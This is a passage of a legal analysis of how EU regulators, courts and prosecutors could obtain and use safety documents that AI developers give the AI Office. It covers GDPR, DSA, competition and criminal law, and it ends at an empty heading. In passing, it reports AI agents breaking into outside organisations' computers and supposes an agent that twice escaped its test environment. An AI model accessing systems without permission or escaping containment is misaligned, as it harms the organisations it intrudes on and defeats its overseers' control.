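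The GDPR applies to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, who process it on a controller's behalf. A developer that trains a model on posts from a patients' forum is normally a controller. Article 31 requires it to cooperate with the data protection authority on request. Under Article 58(1), the authority can order the developer to provide any information the authority requires for its tasks. The authority can also audit the developer's data processing and obtain access to all necessary information, personal data, premises and equipment. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

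The authority can use these powers to demand the same documents that the developer sent to the AI Office. It could order the developer to hand over its Annex XI documentation to find out where the training data came from, or to hand over the part of its Model Report that describes tests of whether the model leaks personal data. As in PVC II, a fresh request avoids the limits on reusing copies collected for another purpose.

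The developer could object to an order for more information than the authority needs. For example, an authority investigating the use of patients' data would find it hard to explain why it needed the results of tests on biological weapons. Article 58(4) also subjects the authority's powers to procedural safeguards under EU and national law, including the right to go to court. But the developer cannot refuse to hand over a document merely because it was written for the AI Office.

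The main advantage a firewall at the AI Office could give a developer is that an authority that knows nothing about the patients' forum may not think to ask about it. How long this advantage lasts depends on what the authority learns elsewhere. Some authorities already question AI companies regularly. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reports on the commission's supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. It covers matters such as the legal basis for using personal data, and includes a section on what happens when the commission finds evidence of non-compliance.

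The AI Act offers one firm protection against GDPR fines, for developers that involve a data protection authority from the start. Article 57 requires data protection authorities to be involved in a sandbox if the system being tested uses personal data. As the Joint Opinion explains, Article 57(12) rules out GDPR fines if the authority was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with the GDPR. The developer must also follow that guidance in good faith. The protection is narrow, because a sandbox runs for a limited time before a product launch and the AI Office's own sandbox is for AI systems. A developer reporting an accident with a model already on the market would not benefit.

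### Breach notices

Sometimes a developer has to inform the data protection authority directly. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the controller has done about it. If the controller doesn't yet have all the facts, it can supply them in stages.

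A breach in this sense is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A chatbot showing one user's conversations to another is a breach, but a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is not, however serious the harm.

A data protection authority may hear of a breach before the AI Office does. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days longer to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office than the GDPR normally allows for notifying the data protection authority. Another company may also report first. If an AI agent copies customer records from a retailer's server, the retailer, as controller of those records, has to notify its own data protection authority, and the developer does not control what that notice contains.

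Controllers must also keep a record of every breach, including those they don't have to report. A data protection authority can demand this record, so it can still learn about breaches that a developer considered too minor to report.

The Commission has proposed to relax the rule that controllers must report data breaches to the authority within 72 hours. The change is part of a second omnibus, which amends the GDPR and other digital laws and is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to IHREC, which opposed the change, controllers would have to report a breach only if it was likely to create a "high risk" for people. The proposal would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. In *EU AI Act*, an overview updated in late October, Fazlioglu (2026) still expected the two packages to bring more changes to the GDPR and the AI Act, and the 72-hour rule appears to remain in force. If the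 amendment passes, data protection authorities will receive fewer notices, and information from the AI Office will become more valuable to them.

### The call for a legal basis to share confidential information

On 17 July 2026, nine days after the legislators signed the Omnibus, the EDPB (2026) called on the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators with different areas of competence to share information, including confidential information relevant to enforcement. *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, spoke of "practical challenges" in cooperating under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

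A developer could cite this call against a data protection authority that had received the developer's documents from the AI Office, arguing that the authorities would not need to ask for a general right to exchange confidential information if they already had one. The call is also consistent with the AI Act's lack of an express provision for passing model files to data protection authorities. The GDPR doesn't fill that gap because, as Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note, EU data protection law doesn't regulate cooperation with other public authorities.

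But the EDPB's call for a "clear" legal basis is weak evidence that any particular transfer lacks one, because a basis may already exist that is unclear or limited to certain cases. The Digital Markets Act already lets data protection authorities use companies' reports on consumer profiling, and Article 77 of the AI Act allows exchanges about AI systems. In *EDPB high level meeting in Dublin further deepens consistency and enforcement cooperation*, the EDPB's chair, Talus, presents the proposal as a way to give regulators more legal certainty. Regulators who want new powers also have a reason to stress the defects of their existing ones, and their view does not bind the EU courts.

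The EDPB's call is more useful as a warning that a firewall might not last. If legislators adopted what the EDPB wants, the law could expressly permit the AI Office to give model documentation to data protection authorities. This would probably satisfy Spanish Banks, and the authorities could then use the documents as evidence. An AI Office policy could still prevent the transfer, unless the new law made exchanges compulsory.

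### The joint guidelines and the GDPR procedural regulation

The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. The AI Office is drafting them with the EDPB, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission planned to publish a draft for consultation within months, without waiting for legislators to finish amending the law. In June, a draft still seemed close and a final version possible by the end of the year. By early December, neither body appeared to have published a draft.

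An EDPB legal officer, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, outlined the guidelines' contents at a conference in Dublin. According to Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, they will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. These topics do not include the exchange of information between authorities, so the guidelines may not settle whether Article 77 applies to the AI Office, and they would not bind the courts if they did.

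The AI Act's transparency requirements could affect what data protection authorities see. Pažereckaitė said that meeting them can help a company meet its general accountability duties under the GDPR. A developer that wants credit for this will have to show the data protection authority its AI Act documentation, which the authority can then use to look for infringements.

Once a data protection authority opens a case, other authorities are likely to learn what it finds. In cross-border cases, the authority where the company has its main EU establishment normally leads, and it must exchange all relevant information with the other data protection authorities concerned. But under Article 61(3) of the GDPR, an authority that receives information through a request for assistance may use it only for the purpose of that request.

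A new regulation, Regulation 2025/2518, will set deadlines for these cross-border cases. It was published on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, and entered into force on 1 January 2026. It will apply from 2 April 2027, and only to investigations opened after that date, as McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains. It will not cover purely domestic cases, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*.

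McCann FitzGerald expects the binding deadlines to put pressure on data protection authorities to finish investigations promptly. That would give them a reason to start with existing documents, such as a developer's AI Act file, which describes the training data in a format set by law.

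## Competition authorities and platform regulators

The Commission also enforces EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the officials who enforce these laws already work for the institution that holds its documents, whereas a data protection authority has to request them. A developer's protection therefore depends mainly on limits on what those officials may use.

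### The consent rule for the Digital Services Act

Suppose a social network builds a chatbot on its own model and adds it to its app. The AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot, while another Commission team checks under the DSA whether the company foresaw that the chatbot would spread illegal material. The company has told the AI Office that its testers easily made the chatbot produce such material, and the DSA team would like to cite this.

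According to Recital 32 of the Omnibus, authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act or the DSA to enforce the other law "only provided the undertaking agrees". This also applies to national authorities, some of which enforce both laws. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for example, hosts the national coordinator for the DSA, so it would need a company's consent before using an AI Act file in a DSA case.

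No article of the AI Act repeats the consent rule, and a recital can't impose a duty by itself. But two articles support the rule for much of the information about AI systems. Article 75a(8) restricts the use of what the AI Office collects under Article 75a to the purpose of the AI Act. Article 79(5) of the DSA likewise restricts the use of what the Commission learns from information requests, interviews and inspections under the DSA to the purpose of that law. Recital 32 makes clear that enforcing the DSA is not one of the AI Act's purposes, even though both laws deal with some of the same risks.

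Neither article mentions consent. Read strictly, the word "only" in Article 75a(8) rules out using the information in a DSA case even if the company consents. But the company could itself send the same documents to the DSA team, so a court would have little reason to ignore its consent.

Consent is harder to determine when a platform licenses its chatbot from another developer, because the recital refers to "the undertaking" as if only one company were involved. The platform might gladly agree to the use of the developer's test results if they showed that the developer had hidden a flaw. The company that supplied the information is probably the one that must consent, since the rule exists to protect it, but the recital does not say so.

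Refusing consent may not gain a company much. Under Article 67 of the DSA, the Commission can demand information from the platform and from other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected infringement, which could include the developer. As in PVC II, it can obtain the same test results again and use the new copies as evidence. But after a refusal, the DSA team must state a purpose and ask only for what its own case needs.

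Other parts of recital 32 encourage the two teams to work together. When the AI Office assesses an AI system inside a large platform, it should start from the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the DSA requires. The AI Office needs permission to use the full documents, but platforms must publish versions of these reports, which it can read without permission. Platforms may remove confidential passages from the published versions.

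The DSA team may also ask the AI Office for its opinion on the outcome of a risk assessment under the AI Act, or on whether one of the Act's prohibitions applies. An opinion on a point of law need not reveal anything about the company. But if the AI Office advises that the chatbot's safeguards are weak, it will probably be relying on the company's own tests. The DSA team would then know where to investigate, even if it could not cite the tests.

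It is uncertain whether the consent rule covers files about models. The recital refers to information obtained under any part of each regulation, which would include a Model Report, and it mentions the Commission's powers over general-purpose models integrated into platforms. But the recital explains an article about AI systems, and no article expressly limits the use of model files. A court that refused to apply Spanish Banks to those files would be unlikely to protect them because of half a sentence in a recital. The recital is more useful to a developer as support for the Spanish Banks argument than on its own.

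### Barriers between Commission departments

The consent rule covers only the AI Act and the DSA. For the other laws the Commission enforces, a company must rely on the purpose clause of the law under which the Commission collected the information.

| Law under which the Commission collected the information | Permitted use as evidence | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 75a (AI systems) | The purpose of the AI Act | DSA enforcement, if the company agrees |
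| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (models) | No express limit | None needed |
| DSA (requests, interviews and inspections) | The purpose of the DSA | AI Act enforcement, if the company agrees |
| Digital Markets Act | The purposes of that Act | Profiling reports for the GDPR; planned mergers for merger control |
| Regulation 1/2003 (competition) | The purpose for which the Commission acquired it | Exchanges with national competition authorities and courts |

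The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, which also enforces the DSA. DG CONNECT and the competition department, DG COMP, jointly enforce the Digital Markets Act. None of these laws requires the departments to keep their files or staff apart, and the Commission does not appear to have published an internal rule that does.

Before the Commission adopts an important decision, the department in charge normally consults other departments with an interest in it. DG COMP might therefore see a draft AI Act decision about a company it is investigating.

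The AI Office might learn during a model evaluation that a developer keeps the best version of its model for its own products and gives rivals a worse one. If the developer is dominant, this might be an abuse under competition law. DG COMP could treat the information as a lead under Dow Benelux and use Regulation 1/2003 to demand the developer's contracts and internal emails. The developer could object if DG COMP cited the evaluation itself, but might never learn what prompted the demand.

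A firewall could add protection here by barring AI Office staff from mentioning the matter to DG COMP, which current law probably allows.

### Yearly reports to competition authorities

Article 74(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, requires national market surveillance authorities to report once a year to the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities. The report must contain any information from their market surveillance that "may be of potential interest" for applying EU competition rules.

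For example, an authority that examines a credit-scoring system might find that several banks use it and that it pools each bank's lending terms. This might not breach the AI Act, but a competition authority would want to know whether the banks were using the system to coordinate prices.

The threshold for reporting is low, and the article makes no exception for information that came from the AI Office. A national authority that obtains model information under Article 75(3) and notices something relevant to competition must report it, even if the AI Office has a firewall. The authority must still protect the developer's secrets, because Article 74(14) keeps the confidentiality rules of Article 78 in force.

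A competition authority that receives such a report could argue that Article 74(2) gives the express permission that Spanish Banks requires, because the article refers to applying competition law. That probably reads too much into it. An annual summary of information that might be of interest looks more like a source of leads than of evidence, and the duty to send copies in Spanish Banks did not amount to such permission either.

 

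It is unclear whether Article 74(2) binds the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. The arguments are largely the same as those over Article 77, but the case for binding the AI Office is weaker here. The Commission would have to report to itself, which suggests that the drafters had only national authorities in mind.

The AI Office therefore probably has no duty to send these yearly reports. If so, it also can't rely on Article 74(2) to give confidential information to a national competition authority. Either way, the article doesn't apply to the AI Office's work on models.

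### Exchange among competition authorities

Once a competition authority has gathered its own evidence, other competition authorities can obtain it fairly easily. Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission and national competition authorities to give each other any matter of fact or law, including confidential information, and to use it as evidence.

Section 50d of the German Competition Act, in the 2025 text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry), restates the conditions. The recipient may use the information as evidence only to apply the EU rules on cartels and abuse of dominance, or to apply national competition law in parallel in the same case, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. The recipient must meet further conditions before using the information to punish individuals, and separate rules protect statements by companies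 that confess to a cartel.

DG COMP could not use Article 12 to give the AI Office's papers to a national competition authority as evidence, because the Commission collected those papers to supervise AI. But if DG COMP demanded the same contract in its own investigation, it could send the contract to any national competition authority working on the same subject.

The court confirmed in FSL that Article 12 doesn't govern information from outside this network. If a market surveillance authority sends a competition authority a document, any limit on its use must come from the AI Act, the Spanish Banks judgment or national law.

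### Two German gateways

Two provisions of German law let authorities with different tasks exchange a company's secrets. Section 50f of the Competition Act has a broad rule in its first paragraph and a narrower one in its second. The other provision is section 9(5) of the AI implementing law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in July 2026.

| | Section 50f(1) | Section 50f(2) | Section 9(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
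| Who may exchange | Competition, regulatory, data protection and consumer authorities | Competition authorities with the financial supervisor BaFin, the Bundesbank, social insurance supervisors and media regulators | AI Act authorities, fundamental-rights authorities, data protection authorities and the Bundeskartellamt, among others |
| Condition | Necessary for their respective tasks | Necessary for their respective tasks | Strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act and the implementing law |
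| Trade secrets | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Use in the recipient's own proceedings | Allowed | No express rule | Allowed |

Under section 50f(1), the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's federal competition authority, could give a developer's confidential contract to a data protection authority, which could cite it in a GDPR case. Section 50f(2) is narrower and also excludes anything the competition authorities obtained through the European network or under the Digital Markets Act.

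The AI implementing law encourages contact but sets a stricter condition for exchanging information. Section 9(4) requires market surveillance authorities to involve the Bundeskartellamt when their work affects its responsibilities. The government's explanation of the bill in the Bundestag presents this as a way to draw on the Bundeskartellamt's expertise.

If the Bundesnetzagentur finds, while investigating a recruitment tool, that the developer of the underlying model gives rival toolmakers a worse version, section 9(5) probably doesn't allow it to pass the file to the Bundeskartellamt, because enforcing competition law is not a task under the AI Act. But the yearly report under Article 74(2) is such a task, so the Bundesnetzagentur could share whatever that report strictly requires. Recipients could then use the information "in their proceedings", which section 9(5) does not limit to proceedings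 about AI.

The Bundesnetzagentur might instead rely on section 50f(1), which covers "regulatory authorities". The agency is one when it regulates telecommunications and energy networks, but it is debatable whether it acts as one when it supervises AI. A developer would argue that the stricter condition in section 9(5) would be pointless if the agency could avoid it by citing an older law.

Neither gateway can override EU law, and both preserve existing bans on using evidence, so a developer could invoke Article 75a(8) or Spanish Banks in a German case. The gateways therefore matter most for information that German authorities collect themselves.

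Under section 9(7) of the implementing law, officials who pass BaFin's confidential information to a foreign body must tell that body to use it only for the purpose for which they sent it. The law has no equivalent provision for recipients in Germany.

### Competition cases that depend on data protection law

In February 2019, the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook, now Meta, from combining data on users' Facebook activity with data from other services and websites without their valid consent. It found that the company dominated the German market for private social networks and had abused that position through its terms of use. It used the GDPR as the standard for deciding whether the terms were excessive. Critics objected that applying data protection law was not a competition authority's role.

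In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (July 2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine whether a dominant company complies with the GDPR when this bears on a competition case. According to Germany's contribution to the OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), if a data protection authority has already decided whether the conduct complies with the GDPR, the competition authority must follow that decision. If it has not, the competition authority must consult it. The Court based these requirements on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties.

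In a position paper on data protection and competition law, the EDPB (2025) stresses that the ruling makes cooperation compulsory in some cases. It adds that the amount of cooperation varies widely between Member States and that EU law doesn't harmonise it.

Consulting another authority means telling it something about the case. If the Bundeskartellamt suspected that a dominant developer had exploited patients by collecting their forum posts, it would have to describe the practice to a data protection authority. That authority could then use the description as a lead for its own investigation.

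It is unclear whether the duty to consult covers sharing documents. Germany's note to the OECD points out that the judgment does not address the exchange of confidential information, and that EU law had no general rules on such exchanges between competition and data protection authorities. A competition authority could meet its duty by describing the conduct and asking a legal question, without revealing the company's secrets. Where German law applies, section 50f(1) allows the authority to share those secrets.

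Such contacts were already routine in Germany. In October 2023, the Bundeskartellamt accepted commitments from Google on combining users' data across more than 25 services. It consulted the Commission extensively to avoid overlap with the Digital Markets Act, and exchanged views with German data protection authorities. It also consulted data protection authorities about Apple's rules on tracking by apps.

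The reasoning in Meta could also apply to the AI Act. If a competition authority wanted to argue that a dominant developer had gained an unfair advantage by ignoring its duties on training data or safety testing, it would, by analogy, have to ask the AI Office whether the developer had breached the Act. A policy of never answering such questions would be hard to reconcile with the duty of sincere cooperation. But the AI Office could explain how it interprets the Act without handing over what the developer had disclosed.

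According to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026), Commission services and the EDPB have agreed to work together on guidance about how competition law and data protection law interact. They are building on their joint guidelines on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR, which they first released for consultation in October 2025.

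Those earlier guidelines mostly help companies comply. The EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* lists topics such as valid consent, third-party app stores, data portability and messaging services. The new guidance is also meant to help public authorities, so it may explain when they should consult each other. Guidance can't create a legal gateway, so the EDPB has asked for legislation.

### Fines from two authorities

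Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). This principle can apply to large administrative fines as well as criminal penalties, so it could stop a second authority from fining a company for something the AI Office has already punished, though the Court of Justice allows exceptions.

The leading case concerns bpost, Belgium's main postal company. In 2011, the postal regulator fined it €2.3 million for a discount scheme that the regulator considered discriminatory. In 2012, the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same scheme. A court later annulled the regulator's decision because the scheme was not discriminatory, and bpost argued that the competition authority could no longer punish it for the same facts.

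In bpost (2022), the Court of Justice held that two authorities may each pursue a company for the same facts if they enforce laws with different legitimate aims. Clear rules must allow the company to foresee that both might act and that they would coordinate. The authorities must coordinate their proceedings sufficiently and conduct them close together in time, and the penalties as a whole must match the seriousness of the offences. The Court noted that a legal provision for cooperation and information exchange would be a suitable framework for this coordination.

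The judgment gives authorities a reason to coordinate. Suppose intruders exploit a developer's poor security and steal both its model and its users' conversations. The AI Office fines the developer for failing to secure the model, and a data protection authority wants to fine it under the GDPR for the same failure. If the AI Office had refused all contact with the data protection authority, the developer could argue that the two cases were uncoordinated and that the second fine was unlawful. A strict firewall could therefore prevent another authority from punishing a serious breach of its own law, and the AI Office would come under pressure to relax the firewall.

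Authorities can coordinate their cases without sharing the developer's disclosures, though, and the legislators evidently thought so too. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, authorities should respect *ne bis in idem*, and the same sentence makes the use of information depend on the company's consent. They should also exchange views regularly and take account of earlier fines for the same conduct.

A firewall could likewise let officials discuss the timing of their cases and the size of the fines, but not what the developer disclosed. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including any penalties, so another authority can learn of a fine without seeing the file. Even so, officials who discuss why they are each investigating a company may give each other leads.

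The Act's rules on fines require less coordination for models than for systems. When the AI Office fines the provider of an AI system, Article 99(7) requires it to consider fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct under other laws. Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, refers only to proportionality in general. The Commission would still have to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights when fining model developers.

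The protection against double punishment also requires an earlier final decision that punishes or clears the company. If the AI Office investigates an AI system and finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it must close the case by a formal decision. That decision might count if it rests on an assessment of the facts. A decision that only makes a company's commitments binding is less likely to count, because it need not settle whether the company broke the law. A developer whose safety disclosure leads only to informal talks with the AI Office has no such decision to cite, so other authorities could fine it without having coordinated with the AI Office.

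## Prosecutors and criminal courts

Most of the authorities described so far can fine a company or take its product off the market. Prosecutors can also seek prison sentences for its engineers and managers. An engineer may describe an accident less frankly if the account could be used against them personally than if only the company's money were at risk.

### Offences that a safety disclosure could reveal

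The AI Act creates no crimes. National law determines whether the conduct described in a safety report is criminal, although EU directives have made some of these laws similar across member states.

A 2013 directive requires Member States to punish people who intentionally enter a computer system without permission. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the break-ins. In many countries, a person who foresaw a result and accepted it counts as having intended it. If a Model Report recorded that an agent had already escaped twice from its test environment, a prosecutor could argue that whoever approved the next test had accepted the risk.

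Reports about unlawful content carry a different risk because they may describe crimes. A developer might tell the AI Office that its model can produce sexual images of children. Any user who made such images committed a crime, and in some countries the testers who generated them to check the safeguards may have too.

Many countries also punish negligence that causes death or injury. If a chatbot's medical advice killed someone, earlier test results would show what the developer knew about the danger. French courts can convict the company itself. German criminal law punishes only individuals, though a company can receive an administrative fine for its managers' offences.

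The European Public Prosecutor's Office has little role in such cases, because it prosecutes only crimes against the EU's financial interests, such as subsidy fraud. If the AI Office found that a developer had lied to win an EU research grant, the Commission would have to report it to the Prosecutor's Office, and a firewall could not prevent this. National prosecutors handle other crimes.

### Asking the Commission for documents and witnesses

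The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to report suspected crimes to national prosecutors, so a firewall could forbid its staff from reporting them on their own initiative. It is much harder for the AI Office to refuse a national court's request for help.

In the leading case, an examining judge in Groningen was investigating a charge of forgery against the managers of a fish market in the Dutch port of Lauwersoog. The managers appeared to have run a black market in breach of fishing quota rules. The judge wanted to see reports by Commission inspectors who had visited the Netherlands, and perhaps to question the inspectors. The Commission refused, arguing that the reports were internal and that producing them could harm its relations with Member States. It offered a summary of the facts and one or more staff witnesses instead, but the judge would not accept its conditions.

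In *J. J. Zwartveld and others* (1990), the Court of Justice held that the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties requires the Commission to help national courts. It found that the EU's privileges and immunities don't excuse the Commission from this duty, because they exist only to protect the EU's functioning and independence. The Commission had to produce the requested documents and let its officials testify unless it gave the Court of Justice "imperative reasons" for refusing.

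The Commission sent the Court its Dutch inspection reports but objected to giving the judge the individual facts in them. It argued that people named in the reports might face legal proceedings, and that prosecuting fishermen was a task for national authorities, whose work it merely monitored. In a second order in *J. J. Zwartveld and others* (1990), the Court accepted that the Commission may refuse to disclose information to protect third parties' rights, or if disclosure would jeopardise its own tasks. But the Commission had produced no evidence of either risk. The Court ordered it to hand over the information in its reports about Lauwersoog and to let its officials testify about it. Only four reports concerned the port, and the judge received nothing about other places.

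As with requests from market surveillance authorities, the AI Office could argue that transfers would discourage developers from volunteering information. Zwartveld allows that kind of argument but requires evidence, for example that developers sent fewer reports after an earlier transfer.

The Commission might also try to limit Zwartveld to cases that enforce EU rules. The Dutch judge was dealing with breaches of fishing quotas, whereas a prosecutor investigating a death caused by a chatbot would be applying national law alone. The first order gives this distinction some support, since it describes the Dutch case as one about infringements of Community rules. But the charge was forgery under the Dutch penal code, and the Court has since described the duty to cooperate with national authorities in more general terms.

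If the Commission produces a document, the criminal court can probably use it as evidence. Spanish Banks might suggest otherwise, since developers give the AI Office information for supervision, not prosecution. But the inspectors in Zwartveld had also gathered their facts for supervision, and the Court did not restrict their use in the criminal case. In Postbank, the Court of First Instance also declined to apply the limits on national authorities to national courts, though that was a dispute between private parties.

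In SEP, which Lexploria reproduces, the Court of Justice required the Commission to give a company the chance to go to court before the Commission sent national authorities a document the company claimed was confidential. A developer could ask for the same chance before the Commission sends anything. A prosecutor would reply that SEP concerned competition files and that warning a suspect could ruin a criminal investigation.

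### Why prosecutors can't seize the AI Office's files

Protocol No 7 to the EU treaties exempts the EU's buildings from searches and makes its archives "inviolable". The Court of Justice explained what this means after Slovenian authorities searched the country's central bank in July 2016. They were investigating the governor and other staff over a bank's restructuring, and took the governor's emails and electronic files for 2012 to 2014. The central bank objected that some of the material belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank (ECB).

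In *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled against Slovenia. It defined the EU's archives as all documents that EU institutions or their representatives and staff have produced or received in their work, wherever they keep them. Even if a seizure would do no harm, national authorities may seize such documents only with the institution's agreement or, if it refuses, an order from the EU courts.

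The AI Office's copy of a Model Report is therefore protected from seizure. The notes of outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission are probably protected too, even if stored on the experts' own computers. A prosecutor would have to ask the Commission for those notes, even if they were the only record of what the model did.

The developer's own copy is unlikely to have this protection. The Court extended the protection to papers at the Slovenian central bank because national central banks and the ECB form a single, closely integrated system. A company that the AI Office supervises has no such relationship with the Office.

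Copies held by national market surveillance authorities are harder to classify. These authorities cooperate with the AI Office, but they don't share in its decisions the way central bank governors share in the ECB's. The case for protection is strongest when an authority gathers facts on the AI Office's behalf, because it is acting more like the Commission's representative.

Article 19 of the EU's Staff Regulations forbids officials from revealing in legal proceedings what they have learned at work unless their institution permits it. The institution may refuse only if the EU's interests require it and refusal would not expose the official to criminal consequences. In Zwartveld, the Court of Justice reviewed the Commission's reasons for withholding permission, so the AI Office does not have unlimited discretion to stop its staff from disclosing what they know.

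### National officials who must report crimes

National officials often have a duty to report offences to prosecutors that AI Office staff don't have. If a French market surveillance official learns at work of an offence above the most minor class, Article 40 of the French code of criminal procedure requires the official to inform the prosecutor. Article 331 of the Italian code imposes a similar duty. Germany has no general duty of this kind for officials outside law enforcement.

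| Country | When an official or authority must act | What the prosecutor receives | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 40 | On learning at work of a crime or intermediate offence | Prompt notice and all related information and documents | The article sets no penalty for failing to report |
| Italy, Article 331 | On learning at work of an offence, even if nobody has identified a suspect | A written report without delay | Only offences that prosecutors can pursue without a victim's complaint; failing to report is itself an offence |
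| Germany, section 41 of the Act on Regulatory Offences | On finding signs of a crime while pursuing an administrative fine | The case | No general duty to report what an official reads outside such a case |

The same incident report could therefore be treated differently in each country. Suppose a developer whose agent has entered a hospital's computers sends its Article 55 report to market surveillance authorities in France, Italy and Germany. The French official would have to tell a prosecutor. The Italian official would first have to check whether the offence requires a complaint from the victim. Italian law requires one for the basic form of unauthorised computer access but not for aggravated forms. The German official would generally not have to tell a prosecutor unless the authority was already pursuing a fine.

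German prosecutors can still demand information from other authorities. Austrian law is particularly strict about such requests. Its code of criminal procedure, quoted in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025), entitles prosecutors to call on all public authorities for help. If a request concerns proceedings against a specific person, an authority can rely only on secrecy rules that expressly apply to the criminal courts too. Otherwise it must explain in detail why an overriding public interest prevents it from complying. Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't mention criminal courts, so an Austrian market surveillance authority could not easily use it to refuse.

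National reporting duties may also apply when officials help the AI Office. Under Article 75a(5), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, national officials who inspect on the AI Office's behalf exercise their powers under national law. A French inspector who found evidence of a crime could therefore be bound both by Article 40 to report it and by the EU's secrecy rules. The same conflict could arise for experts who return to their own authorities after a loan to the AI Office.

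### Whether Article 78(4) frees officials to report

Article 78 of the AI Act resolves part of this conflict. Under paragraph 4, the article's confidentiality rules don't affect the duty of "the parties concerned" to provide information under national criminal law. A developer therefore can't resist a prosecutor's order by arguing that it wrote a document in confidence for the AI Office. The developer must also still make any report to the police that national law requires.

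It is less clear whether an official is one of "the parties concerned". The phrase more naturally means companies and other people involved in a case, since paragraph 4 deals separately with authorities, preserving their rights and duties "with regard to the exchange of information". Sending a report to a prosecutor under Article 40 may count as such an exchange, but paragraph 4 mentions criminal law only in relation to the parties concerned.

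EU financial law was clearer, because the old directive on financial markets lifted professional secrecy in "cases covered by criminal law". In *CJEU Case C-358/16 / Judgment* (2018), the Court of Justice held that this allowed authorities to share and use confidential information for national criminal proceedings, but not for an order removing a company director for lacking a good reputation. A developer could argue that legislators know how to write such an exception and left it out of the AI Act.

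The official's argument is probably better. Article 78(1) requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and national law includes the duty to report crimes. Another purpose of the article is to protect criminal proceedings, so it would be odd if it stopped officials from reporting crimes.

However, Article 78(4) only removes an obstacle in Article 78 and doesn't affect the purpose limit in Article 75a(8) or the Spanish Banks rule. If the AI Office gives a national authority a developer's compelled answers, the developer can object that the authority may not pass them on or let a prosecutor use them as evidence. Spanish Banks also requires the authority to keep the information to itself. A national duty to send all related documents to a prosecutor conflicts with that requirement, and EU law prevails. The official might therefore have to gather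 fresh evidence before reporting. The objection is much weaker when the developer sent the report to the national authority directly.

### Confessions that reached Austrian prosecutors

In a case about a construction cartel, the Court of Justice has ruled on a national duty to give prosecutors a regulator's files. The companies involved included Strabag, according to Crofts (2025) in *EU court curbs sharing of whistleblower statements with damage claimants in Austria*. Prosecutors suspected the companies and their managers of rigging bids for public contracts between 2006 and 2020, a crime punishable in Austria by up to three years in prison.

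In July 2019, two of the companies applied for leniency. Under a leniency programme, a company confesses to a cartel and helps the competition authority in return for a reduced fine or no fine. The cartel court reduced their fine in October 2021. By then, the prosecutors had asked that court and the competition authority for their files. The prosecutors added the companies' confessions to the criminal file, and in December 2021 they told the police to investigate further based on what they had learned.

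The companies argued that nobody would confess to a competition authority if the confession could reach a prosecutor. The Court of Justice accepted that this risk was real but held that EU law allows a national rule requiring authorities to hand over such files, provided the rule doesn't undermine the effectiveness of EU competition law. To meet that condition, the Court relied mainly on restricting who could read the confessions in the criminal file. Other suspects may read them to defend themselves, if a case-by-case assessment allows it, but victims seeking compensation may not. Documents that a company attaches to prove or explain its confession don't get the same protection.

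An AI developer would be in a weaker position than a leniency applicant, because EU directives specifically protect leniency statements and the AI Act has no comparable protection for incident reports. Even the leniency statements reached the prosecutors in the Austrian case. A developer could argue that sending incident reports to prosecutors would undermine the Act by discouraging candour, but the Court found a similar argument insufficient to stop the transfer in that case. Victims might also be able to read a developer's report in the criminal file, because the ban on their access to leniency statements comes from a directive on competition law. The developer would then have to ask the national court to protect its trade secrets.

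The competition authority in turn later learned new facts from the criminal investigation and asked the cartel court to reconsider Strabag's reduced fine, according to Global Construction Review's *Strabag cartel fine more than trebles to €146m after leniency status unravels*. The cartel court refused, but Austria's Supreme Court allowed the authority's appeal in June 2023, and the fine rose to €146 million in March 2026. A developer that leaves something out of an incident report could face a similar problem if prosecutors find the missing facts and share them with its regulators.

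### Searching the developer

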